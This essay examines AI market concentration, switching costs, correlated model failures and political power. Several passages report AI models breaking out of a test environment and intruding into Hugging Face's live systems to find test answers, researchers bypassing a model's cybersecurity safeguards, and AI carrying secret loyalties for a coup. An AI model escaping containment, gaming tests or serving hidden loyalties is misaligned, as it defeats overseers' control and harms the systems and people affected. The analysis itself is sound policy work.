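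The business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI don't permit the transfer he describes, at least by default. Anthropic may not train models on its commercial customers' content, and it assigns those customers any rights it has in the outputs, according to the copy of its terms kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The terms date from June 2025, and ConductAtlas found them unchanged on October 21, 2026. OpenAI similarly promises that it doesn't train on business data by default, that customers own their inputs and outputs, and that a custom model is for the use of the customer that ordered it.

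Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for customers who switch on "Development Partner Mode", which lets Anthropic train on what they submit. For models it designates as "Covered Models", Anthropic may also keep and review inputs and outputs for safety, even if it had agreed not to retain that customer's data. OpenAI may run business data through automated classifiers, partly to understand how people use its services, according to a July 2026 copy at ConductAtlas. Business terms also don't cover a claims file that an employee pastes into a personal account. According to Terms.Law, a lawyer's comparison of the contracts, Anthropic's consumer terms allow training on chats unless the user turns it off.

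The strong form of the July argument, that every correction teaches the seller's model, is therefore hard to reconcile with the contracts. PPC Land points out that Nadella neither estimated how much value leaks out nor cited research that had. A weaker form is still plausible, because a developer can learn which tasks customers pay for without training on their documents, and may then sell its own product for those tasks. Customers also cannot easily check whether a developer is keeping to its contract.

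His complaint about training rights has firmer support. Anthropic's terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, bar customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. Customers may customise Anthropic's models through Anthropic's own service. Suppose the insurer has 20,000 claim letters that Claude drafted and its staff corrected. It owns the letters and can use them to customise Claude. Whether it can use them to train an open-weight replacement depends on what counts as a competing model, and a cautious legal department might advise against it. The insurer would then fail part of the switching test because of its contract, even though its engineers could do the work.

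Nadella finds it ironic that developers claim fair-use rights to train on public data and then restrict how customers can train on their models' outputs. The restriction is meant to stop rivals from distilling an expensive model. Giving customers the right to train models for internal use only would address most of his complaint without letting rivals do this.

Other critics of the developers also have a commercial interest in their arguments. Nadella quoted Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, who wants customers to own their "means of production". Nolan notes that Palantir sells software for using any model without exposing a firm's data, and that Microsoft sells the kind of private environment Nadella recommends. According to The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice*, about half of the data chiefs in a 2024 survey had paused or limited Microsoft's own Copilot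 assistant over a similar fear of exposing company knowledge. Nusca (2026) reports that Mark Ajzenstadt, the chief executive of Limestone Digital, called the July essay both the most important of the year in business AI and the most self-serving.

### Support for both pacing and open models

In September, the day after Amodei called on developers to slow their capability gains, Nadella replied on X. Raj quotes the reply in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access to an AI company). But he wanted closed and open models to thrive side by side, and he wrote that superintelligence "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". He wanted countries, companies and universities all to have a say. According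 to The Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, Microsoft would publish a code of conduct for its own models and ask the public to comment. Microsoft is not a signatory to the 2026 White House accord.

Two days after his reply, Nadella said on the All-In podcast that pacing is ordinary engineering. He said that an agent that hacks into a system to finish its task has a bug, and that a company whose database loses customers' data stops and fixes it. He recommended continuous monitoring that auditors can check, and tests by third parties. In the same conversation, as 林 reports, he compared closed models to Windows and open models to Linux, its free competitor. Open models limit what closed ones can charge. He thinks application companies could not survive if model developers took all the profit.

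The comparison with a database fits closed models better than open-weight ones, because a developer can withdraw and repair a closed model but can't recall flawed copies of an open-weight one. Also, if only the closed developers stop to fix a fault, open-weight developers a few months behind can use the pause to catch up. Nadella can consistently support both pacing and open models only if the leading open-weight developers agree to pause as well.

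### Cheap models and the cost of leaving a cloud

Javaid Sofi's criticism in ProMarket starts from the switching test. Sofi thinks companies should follow Nadella's advice, but asks who profits when they all do. If customers can easily replace one model with another, model developers can no longer charge a premium. Customers still need somewhere to run the model and store their data, and Microsoft sells both services through Azure, its cloud platform.

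Business strategists call this "commoditize your complement". A complement is something people buy alongside a product, as drivers buy fuel for their cars. When fuel gets cheaper, drivers can afford to pay more for the car. A company gains when competition lowers the price of its complement while its own product stays hard to replace. Microsoft did this with MS-DOS, the operating system it licensed to any PC maker that wanted it. Computers became cheap and interchangeable while MS-DOS stayed hard to replace, and most of the profit went to Microsoft.

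Whether the same thing happens in AI depends on how hard it is to switch cloud providers. Suppose the insurer pays $5 million a year for its model and $3 million for cloud services, and competition then cuts the model bill to $2 million. If the insurer could switch at no cost, it would keep the whole $3 million saving, because a provider that raised its price would lose the business. But if switching would cost $6 million, or $2 million a year spread over three years, its current provider could raise its price by up to $2 million a year, two-thirds of the saving, before the insurer gained anything by leaving.

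These figures are invented, but companies do face costs when they leave a cloud provider. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, concluded after a two-year investigation that technical barriers, software licences and egress fees (charges for taking data out) tie customers to their existing cloud. A company that moves a mature system may also have to rebuild the software that feeds it data and retrain the people who run it. The learning loop could make leaving harder, because it adds to the data, tests and tools that the insurer would have to move.

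Microsoft's revenue fits Sofi's reading. Azure brought in more than $75 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while one estimate puts Copilot's revenue at $2 billion to $4 billion a year. Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of more than 11,000 models, lets customers choose models from almost any developer, but the tools and billing stay on Azure. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, sees a pattern across Windows, Office and Azure in which Microsoft first makes a product part of customers' routines, then makes it the default, and only later charges heavily for it.

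But Microsoft also has a lot to lose if models become cheap. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, so if OpenAI lost a third of its value, Microsoft would lose $45 billion on paper. Microsoft has also invested $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft CEO's Claude Fable critique exposes the risks of AI model lock-in*. In June, Microsoft released seven models of its own. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to sell its products through other clouds, although Azure remains its main one. Microsoft still cares which model wins, as Sofi acknowledges, but it supplies the platform whichever model a Foundry customer picks.

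Sofi also turns the comparison with globalisation against Nadella. According to a study by the World Intellectual Property Organization, Chinese labour received about 1 percent of the price of an iPhone 7 and Apple received 42 percent. Apple needed the factories to make the phone, but it owned the product and the relationship with buyers. If models become interchangeable, their developers will be in the same position as the factories. Sofi compares the cloud to a port that everyone else's goods have to pass through.

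The port comparison goes a little too far, since customers can choose from several large clouds and the biggest two lost share during 2026. Some closed models are also available on more than one cloud. Anthropic's terms let customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud or Google's, so a company that changes clouds can sometimes keep its model. Even so, Sofi has identified the weak point in the June essay, which is that a company could pass Nadella's test and still be unable to leave Microsoft.

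The European Union's Data Act addresses this by requiring cloud providers to help customers switch providers and to remove technical and contractual obstacles. From January 2027 it also bans egress fees, which are charges for taking data out. In Britain, the inquiry recommended that the regulator consider investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon have strategic market status, which would let it impose special rules on them. When Sofi wrote, the regulator was relying on steps the two companies had agreed to take on egress fees and interoperability. It had also opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software, which could cover licences that make the software more expensive to run on a rival's cloud.

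Egress fees are the easiest barrier to abolish but may not be the largest. If they made up $600,000 of the insurer's $6 million moving cost, a ban would reduce what its cloud could overcharge from $2 million a year to $1.8 million. Rules that require compatible tools and formats could save the insurer much more, though they are harder to write and enforce. In the meantime, Sofi advises customers to limit their use of services that only one cloud offers and to keep a second cloud in use where they can. He would also change the test to ask whether a company can move the whole system around the model.

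### Which premises hold up

*Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger* recommends asking which parts of the argument would hold up if someone other than Microsoft's chief executive made it. The practical advice would, because a company that writes its own tests, stores its corrections and keeps a second model ready is better protected against price rises and the sudden withdrawal of a model. Sofi, who is critical of Microsoft, gives much the same advice.

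The premise that models absorb customers' expertise is only partly true. The contracts forbid the most direct way of doing this by default, and nobody has measured the other ways. General models may still learn a trade from other sources, so a company could lose its advantage even if it guards its own data carefully.

It is also uncertain whether the value will concentrate in a few models. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of the revenue among specialist developers, but the price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply. Nolan reported in July that open models made up 29 percent of the traffic through one gateway, run by the software company Vercel. If this continues, customers will keep more of the gains, or cloud providers will take them. Microsoft's own efforts to make models cheaper add to this trend.

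The political premise is a forecast, and the evidence for it is indirect. In a Reuters poll cited by Nolan, 33 percent of Americans thought the rapid building of data centres was mostly a good thing, and 77 percent worried that it would raise their electricity bills. These answers show unease about the industry, but they concern data centres and power bills rather than who owns expertise. The comparison with globalisation also suggests that a political reaction would be slower than "not tolerate" implies, since industrial regions lost jobs for many years before trade policy changed.

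Outsourcing cost people their jobs even where many firms were competing, so spreading AI's profits across more companies also might not prevent a backlash. The learning loop protects firms, but it may not protect their workers. When a claims adjuster's corrections become the insurer's token capital, the adjuster gives up knowledge to the insurer, much as Nadella says the insurer gives it up to a developer. He believes that human capital will become more valuable as token capital grows, but an insurer that has stored 20,000 corrections may decide it needs fewer adjusters, and its ownership of the learning loop is unlikely to make the voters who lose those jobs less angry.

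Nadella's proposal does not require more frontier developers. The insurer needs at least one acceptable alternative to its present model, and an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier might be good enough. The insurer would have less bargaining power if five developers became three, but it could still pass the test. Nadella went further in September, when he demanded that a handful of entities not control superintelligence. But he asks for broad representation, which countries and universities could have without training frontier models. Someone who wants few developers, so that they can agree on safety, could therefore accept nearly all of his economic argument. They would disagree with him more over open-weight models, which Nadella values because they limit prices, but whose developers might not join a pause.

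## What happens when many users depend on the same few models

Nadella's switching test is about one company losing one supplier. If thousands of companies rely on the same model or supplier, a single fault can hit them all at once. This kind of shared failure, which a government order caused in June 2026, is the main reason to think that concentration makes the economy fragile.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

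Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. That Friday, the company received a directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

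The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique.

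On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, about 19 days after the order.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe in *Sovereign by necessity?* how businesses that had built the models into their daily work stopped in the middle of tasks. Companies and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary continuity plans did not cover this risk, because those plans deal with faults a supplier can fix, and Anthropic could not undo a legal order.

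Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order came, so few customers can have depended on it heavily, and they could fall back on Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. The same order would be far more disruptive if it applied to a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years. The German broadcaster DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

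### Why insurers find shared failures hard to price

Companies normally insure against rare, expensive events, but insurance works best when those events happen to customers at different times. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI error. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the errors are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. If every claim comes from the failure of one model that all the customers use, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

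The average loss is still $100 million a year, or $10,000 per customer, but the insurer now needs to have $10 billion available. If investors want 8 percent a year for committing that money, the insurer must pay them another $800 million a year, or $80,000 per customer. Hardly anyone would pay $90,000 a year to cover a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues' *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (first published in May 2026) used insurers' public materials to compare 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several products cover losses from a model that invents facts or slowly becomes less accurate, but none of the products compared covers losses that build up across many policyholders when a shared model fails. That risk fails three of the paper's six tests of insurability: the losses aren't independent, their total has no clear upper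 limit, and a premium large enough for the worst case would exceed what customers are willing to pay.

A bad model update can reach customers in every region and industry on the same day, and insurers have no standard measure of its severity, as they do with wind speed for hurricanes. Insurers cover hurricanes, which also hit many customers at once, but each hurricane strikes one region and can be compared with past storms. Leung and colleagues list two other possible causes of simultaneous losses: a security hole in the systems that run a model, and a regulator's decision to pull a model from the market. The second version of their paper has the same date as the order against Anthropic.

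Leung and colleagues consider six ways to share the risk. Two already exist. Developers promise to cover some legal claims over what their models produce, and customers can arrange a second supplier. Companies in one sector could pool their losses, and so could reinsurers, which insure insurers. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a specified event occurs, and governments could cover the largest losses, as the United States does for terrorism. The bonds would need an agreed trigger, and the length of an outage may be a poor measure of customers' losses. In the near term, they expect insurers to cap or exclude claims caused by a model provider's failure, which would leave the risk with customers.

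### How much a spread of suppliers helps

A simple formula shows how much users gain as a group by spreading themselves across suppliers. Suppose each supplier fails in a given year with probability p, and any two suppliers' failures have correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always happen together. H is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, or the HHI divided by 10,000. On average, a fraction p of users is hit each year, and the variance of that fraction is

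p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)H]

A supplier with share s contributes s²p(1 − p) on its own, and these terms add up to Hp(1 − p). Each pair of suppliers adds a term for the chance that they fail together. Because the shares sum to 1, the pair terms add up to r(1 − H)p(1 − p). Adding the two totals gives the formula.

With p at 1 percent, the standard deviation of the share of users hit, in percentage points, is:

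| Suppliers of equal size | Independent failures (r = 0) | Correlated failures (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| A very large number | close to 0 | 7.7 |

The expected share of users affected is 1 percent in every case. With more suppliers, each failure affects fewer users, but the chance that at least one supplier fails is higher. Having more suppliers is better when the damage grows faster than the number of users affected. For example, a hospital whose system goes down can send patients to neighbouring hospitals, unless they rely on the same model.

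Spreading users evenly across four independent suppliers would also let the insurer keep $2.5 billion ready instead of $10 billion. It would run short only if two suppliers failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 1,700 years. If their failures had a correlation of 0.6, the insurer couldn't rely on the smaller reserve, because whenever one supplier failed, each of the others would have a 60 percent chance of failing too.

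Whether several developers' models are disrupted at once depends on the cause. A price dispute or a bad update affects one developer. A fault in a large cloud could take down every developer that rents from it, and a US government order could cover all American developers. An open-weight model hosted on several clouds would keep running if its developer went offline, but a hidden flaw in its parameters would be in every copy.

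### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may get the same questions wrong. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a theory of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision makers adopt the same algorithm. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they showed that this can leave the decision makers worse off overall, even if the algorithm is better than any alternative each of them has.

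Two firms that share a hiring algorithm can be less likely to hire the best applicant than if each relied on its own staff, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either staff. Suppose each firm wants to hire one person, one applicant is far better than the rest, and the firms choose in random order. Each firm's staff recognise the best applicant half the time, independently of the other firm's staff, and a commercial algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. If both firms rely on their staff, the chance that one of them hires the best applicant is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent. If both use the algorithm, the chance is only 70 percent, because when the algorithm misses the best applicant, both firms do.

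Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival relies on staff, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring the best applicant from 37.5 to 52.5 percent. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 32.5 to 35 percent. So both adopt it, and each ends up with a 35 percent chance, lower than the 37.5 percent each would have if both relied on staff.

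The theory assumes a single shared algorithm. If competing models made unrelated mistakes, firms could avoid the problem by using different ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random picks would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance.

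*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how correlated models are in whether they answer each question correctly, and the formula can use this correlation directly. Among 15 models from nine developers, pairs from different developers had a correlation of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. With four equal suppliers and p at 1 percent, those correlations give standard deviations of 7.7 and 7.3 points, about halfway between the values for fully independent suppliers and for a single supplier. This assumes that rare, serious failures are as strongly correlated as ordinary wrong answers.

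*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a very different kind of test. It gave seven models 64 invented trading situations and examined the part of each decision not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Averaging over any number of models would still leave about half the variance of a single model, which implies a correlation just under 0.5. The correlation was higher among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference.

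Correlation alone doesn't determine how likely all models are to fail at once. Suppose four suppliers each fail in 1 percent of years, with a correlation of 0.6. All four might fail together in 0.6 percent of years, or exactly three might fail together in 1.2 percent of years and all four never. Both patterns have the same correlation and the same variance. Chen proves the general point and finds that, in a pool of 67 models from 21 developers, every model missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 percent of the problems, compared with the roughly 2 percent that the models' correlations predicted. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

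Some estimates are much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the errors of older OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. This measure probably overstates how alike the models are, because an error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

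Raghavan himself has since questioned such measurements. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data on 14,042 questions. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. Models can miss the same hard questions without being related. But the researchers had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models missed it, so a mistake that all models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, even those seemed unrelated.

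The raw correlation still matters to users, because a second model that fails on the same cases is a poor backup whatever the reason. If the models share a blind spot in their training data, a developer with different data could help, but if the questions are simply hard, another developer of similar ability would make little difference.

The choice of models may matter more than their number. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. In software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that combining models made programs more reliable, but the gain was less than half of what would be expected if the models failed independently, and it depended heavily on which models were combined.

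Similar decisions also don't always hurt the people affected. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer chose a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if employers had picked applicants independently at random and 75 percent if they had all used the same model for the same job. But some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. In a fuller simulation, where employers competed for staff, they hired best with the newest models, even though these made similar mistakes. Applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted when all employers used the same model, because the few applicants it ranked highly had several offers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely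 that some people are shut out everywhere. They also warn against relying on the popular comparison with single-crop farming.

### Financial exposure to a few AI companies

A shared failure can also have a financial cause. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. The industry increasingly funds itself through share issues, bonds and other borrowing rather than its own cash flow. If AI earns less than expected, many investors and lenders outside the industry would therefore lose money.

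Suppliers also invest in their customers. Microsoft, for example, has put money into Anthropic, which has promised to spend heavily on Microsoft's cloud. If Anthropic got into difficulty, Microsoft could lose part of its investment and an important customer at the same time. The lenders who financed the data centres would also be less sure of being repaid.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier developers are fragile because they borrow far more than they earn and so depend on investors' confidence. If that confidence collapsed, some AI services might close. They think other companies would more likely buy the struggling developers, though prices and the pace of improvement would change. Customers would then be more likely to face higher bills than to lose service suddenly.

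In the formula, r is high for this kind of failure because doubts about AI profits would affect every developer that needs outside money. Ten developers with the same investors and cloud suppliers would be little safer than five. Google and Meta can fall back on their advertising income, so the risk depends on which companies the developers are as well as how many there are.

Banks and investment funds could also be exposed if they let similar models trade for them. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset, with copies of a single AI model trading alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as more of them took part. The researchers then showed every model comments claiming that the estimate of that value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI models, the average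 pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. This was a severe test, because the comments all agreed and included instructions to trade on a lower estimate. Real traders see conflicting news, and some would use other models.

Companies that rely on AI may also become unable to stop. In the theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), financial firms that use AI gradually lose the human skill they would need to replace it, so they remain dependent even after the risks grow to a level that would have deterred them from adopting it.

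### The case for a few large suppliers

All the figures so far assume that every supplier is equally likely to fail, but a large company can spend more on preventing failures. A small developer could hardly match Anthropic's work on its cybersecurity safeguards, for example. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving people from other teams. Together with the American and British governments and private testers, it spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. It has since promised to monitor the most important reports of ways around them 24 hours a day.

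Under this formula, a single supplier needs a failure chance of 0.25 percent to match the standard deviation of four independent suppliers at 1 percent each, which is 5 points. Its expected loss is then a quarter of theirs. If the four have a correlation of 0.6, the single supplier needs to be only 30 percent less likely to fail than each of them, at about 0.7 percent. So the evidence that models share mistakes makes dependence on AI look more dangerous, but it also weakens the argument for having more suppliers. The dangers still differ when the variance is equal, because a single supplier's failure affects every user. At 0.25 percent a year, that would happen about once in 400 years, while four independent suppliers would almost never all fail in the same year.

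It is also uncertain how much a developer's size improves reliability. The bypass that led to the June order was in a model from one of the world's best-funded developers. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the test environment's poor isolation and the decision to run the models with reduced safeguards, neither of which resulted from a lack of money. Better security can also make a service less dependable in everyday use. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier blocks harmless programming requests more often, although it passes these to an older model.

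A customer of a large supplier can keep a backup. If each has a 1 percent chance of being down and their outages are independent, both will be down 0.01 percent of the time. If their outages have a correlation of 0.6, that rises to 0.6 percent, and the backup prevents less than half of the outages the customer would otherwise have. A backup from another developer may therefore add little protection if it runs on the same cloud and is subject to the same government. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines, or on a cloud in another country, would probably keep working through an order like the one in June.

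## How concentrated AI could distort political power

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can stop a leading AI company from selling its newest product. Many critics of concentration worry about the opposite, that a few AI companies will gain too much power over governments. Concentrated AI could distort politics in three ways: companies could buy influence over the rules that govern them, a small group inside a company or a government could use AI to seize power, or a government could use its power over a few companies against its own citizens or other countries. Seizure of power is still a forecast, but events in 2026 provided evidence about the other two.

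### Lobbying, campaign money and dependence

An industry with few firms can lobby more easily than one with many. Suppose a change in the law is worth $100 million to AI developers and a campaign for it costs $10 million. If five equal firms share the gain, each gets $20 million, so any of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. If fifty firms share it, each gets $2 million, so none will pay unless they can organise to split the cost. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about interest groups in 1965.

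OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies' own filings total $5.79 million ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

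The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026). But Google's spending is fairly steady, while Anthropic's nearly tripled in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI's nearly doubled, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (Digi.no).

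These sums are tiny for the companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $8.4 million a year, or 0.013 percent of the $65 billion a year it was earning by the end of July. Campaign spending is already larger. Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a journalist's report that Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and later took back $25 million. The remaining $40 million is nearly seven times what Meta spent on lobbying in the third quarter.

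It is hard to tell how much this spending affects policy. Congress has not passed a federal AI law, but that might be because of lobbying or just because Congress is divided. If the companies have captured American politics, they have done so unevenly, since legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy.

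AI companies also disagree about regulation. POGO notes that some favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that all of the money is on the side of no regulation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported a state safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested something closer to an Illinois bill. The two companies' combined lobbying budget is therefore a poor guide to the policies they support.

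Governments may also become reluctant to act against a company whose products they need. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that as federal agencies use AI for more of their work, including military work, they will have more reason to protect their suppliers from setbacks, until those suppliers are "too big to fail". So far the American government has been willing to act. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and suspended its newest models four months later.

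Both actions were easier because other companies sold similar models. A government with only one acceptable supplier could punish that company only by giving up the technology. The government showed some sign of dependence even in June, since federal agencies were in the first group to regain access to Mythos 5, two weeks after the order.

### Seizing power with few helpers

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government has always needed other people. Officers have to pass on orders, soldiers have to carry them out, and officials have to turn up for work the next day. Any of them can refuse, or warn somebody. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to do these jobs would remove this check, and that a very small group, or even one person, could then take over an established democracy.

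AI could make a plot easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people it needs. Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each with a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. Soldiers often wait to see which side others take, so their decisions aren't independent, but a smaller plot still has fewer people who might expose it.

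Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to help people plotting a coup in three ways. A head of state or a general could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey nobody else. The leader of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, for example in military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. A few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, and use it to gain power step by step until a coup became possible.

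Exclusive access matters because the same abilities are useful for defence. If only one group has a model that can find hidden flaws in military networks, nobody else can find and repair them first. If a rival company, an opposition party or a court's technical staff can use an equally good model, the group loses much of its advantage. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes the related proposal that anyone facing government action, such as a lawsuit, should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case.

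More frontier developers would make exclusive access less likely, but the number of companies is a poor guide to how many people have access. Five companies might each let only their chief executive use the best internal model, with no record of what it did, while a single company could give outside auditors, several government bodies and its own security staff the same access as its executives. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing frontier systems among several parties, auditing models for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers. A single joint project would have to provide most of these safeguards without competition between developers.

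Training models to refuse unlawful orders could restore some of the check that human officers provide. But officers can each judge an order differently, while copies of one model will probably all obey it or all refuse, so whoever trains the model decides for all of them. Amodei worries about fully automated drone armies for much the same reason. He wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with a legal panel or the judiciary holding an off switch, and he wants to ban their use inside the United States.

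Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI that can replace most soldiers and officials. The July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face supports one small part of the argument, because such an intrusion would normally take a team of people. According to The American Conservative, the agents worked together on the attack and communicated through a shared software repository. However, they were looking for test answers, and nobody had ordered the attack.

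No company appears to have exclusive access to a decisive capability, judging by public models. But people plotting to seize power would most likely use a model that a company keeps internal.

### What a government can do with a few companies

A government can direct a handful of companies more easily than a large field. In June the White House had no law written for this purpose, so it used existing export-control law, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A single letter cut off companies and government users in allied countries.

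Having more developers would help protect people from a government that wants to keep a technology away from the public, because every developer would have to comply. But if the government wants help with something most people would object to, such as mass surveillance, it needs only one developer to agree, so having more developers could make that help easier to get.

If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of obeying a government order to withdraw its model, the government gets every model withdrawn 90 percent of the time with one developer, 59 percent with five and 12 percent with twenty. If each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing to help with surveillance, the government finds a willing developer 20 percent of the time with one developer, 67 percent with five and 99 percent with twenty. So having more developers makes it harder for a government to suppress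 models but easier to find a developer that will help with surveillance.

The figures assume that companies decide separately, but a government can threaten all of them with the same law or offer them all the same contract, which makes a large field behave more like a small one. Once people have downloaded copies of an open-weight model, no government can easily take them back, but a government can also download a copy without giving the developer a chance to refuse.

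The US government does not control Chinese developers or copies of American models on foreign servers. This limits what it can suppress, but does not help citizens whose own government has found a willing AI supplier. Those citizens depend on courts, legislatures and the employees who would have to do the work.

### The charge that safety rules protect the leaders

Regulatory capture is when a company or industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Critics argue that Anthropic, which asks for regulation more loudly than its rivals, would benefit most from it. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that only rich companies, not a ten-person start-up, could afford independent testing and compliance with complicated rules. He compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval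 process for generics.

The economic argument holds if everyone has to follow the same rules. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, but less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's. Miller adds that blocking powerful open-weight models would push small firms towards paying companies such as Anthropic for access. Both effects could occur even if everyone who wrote the rules sincerely wanted to prevent disasters.

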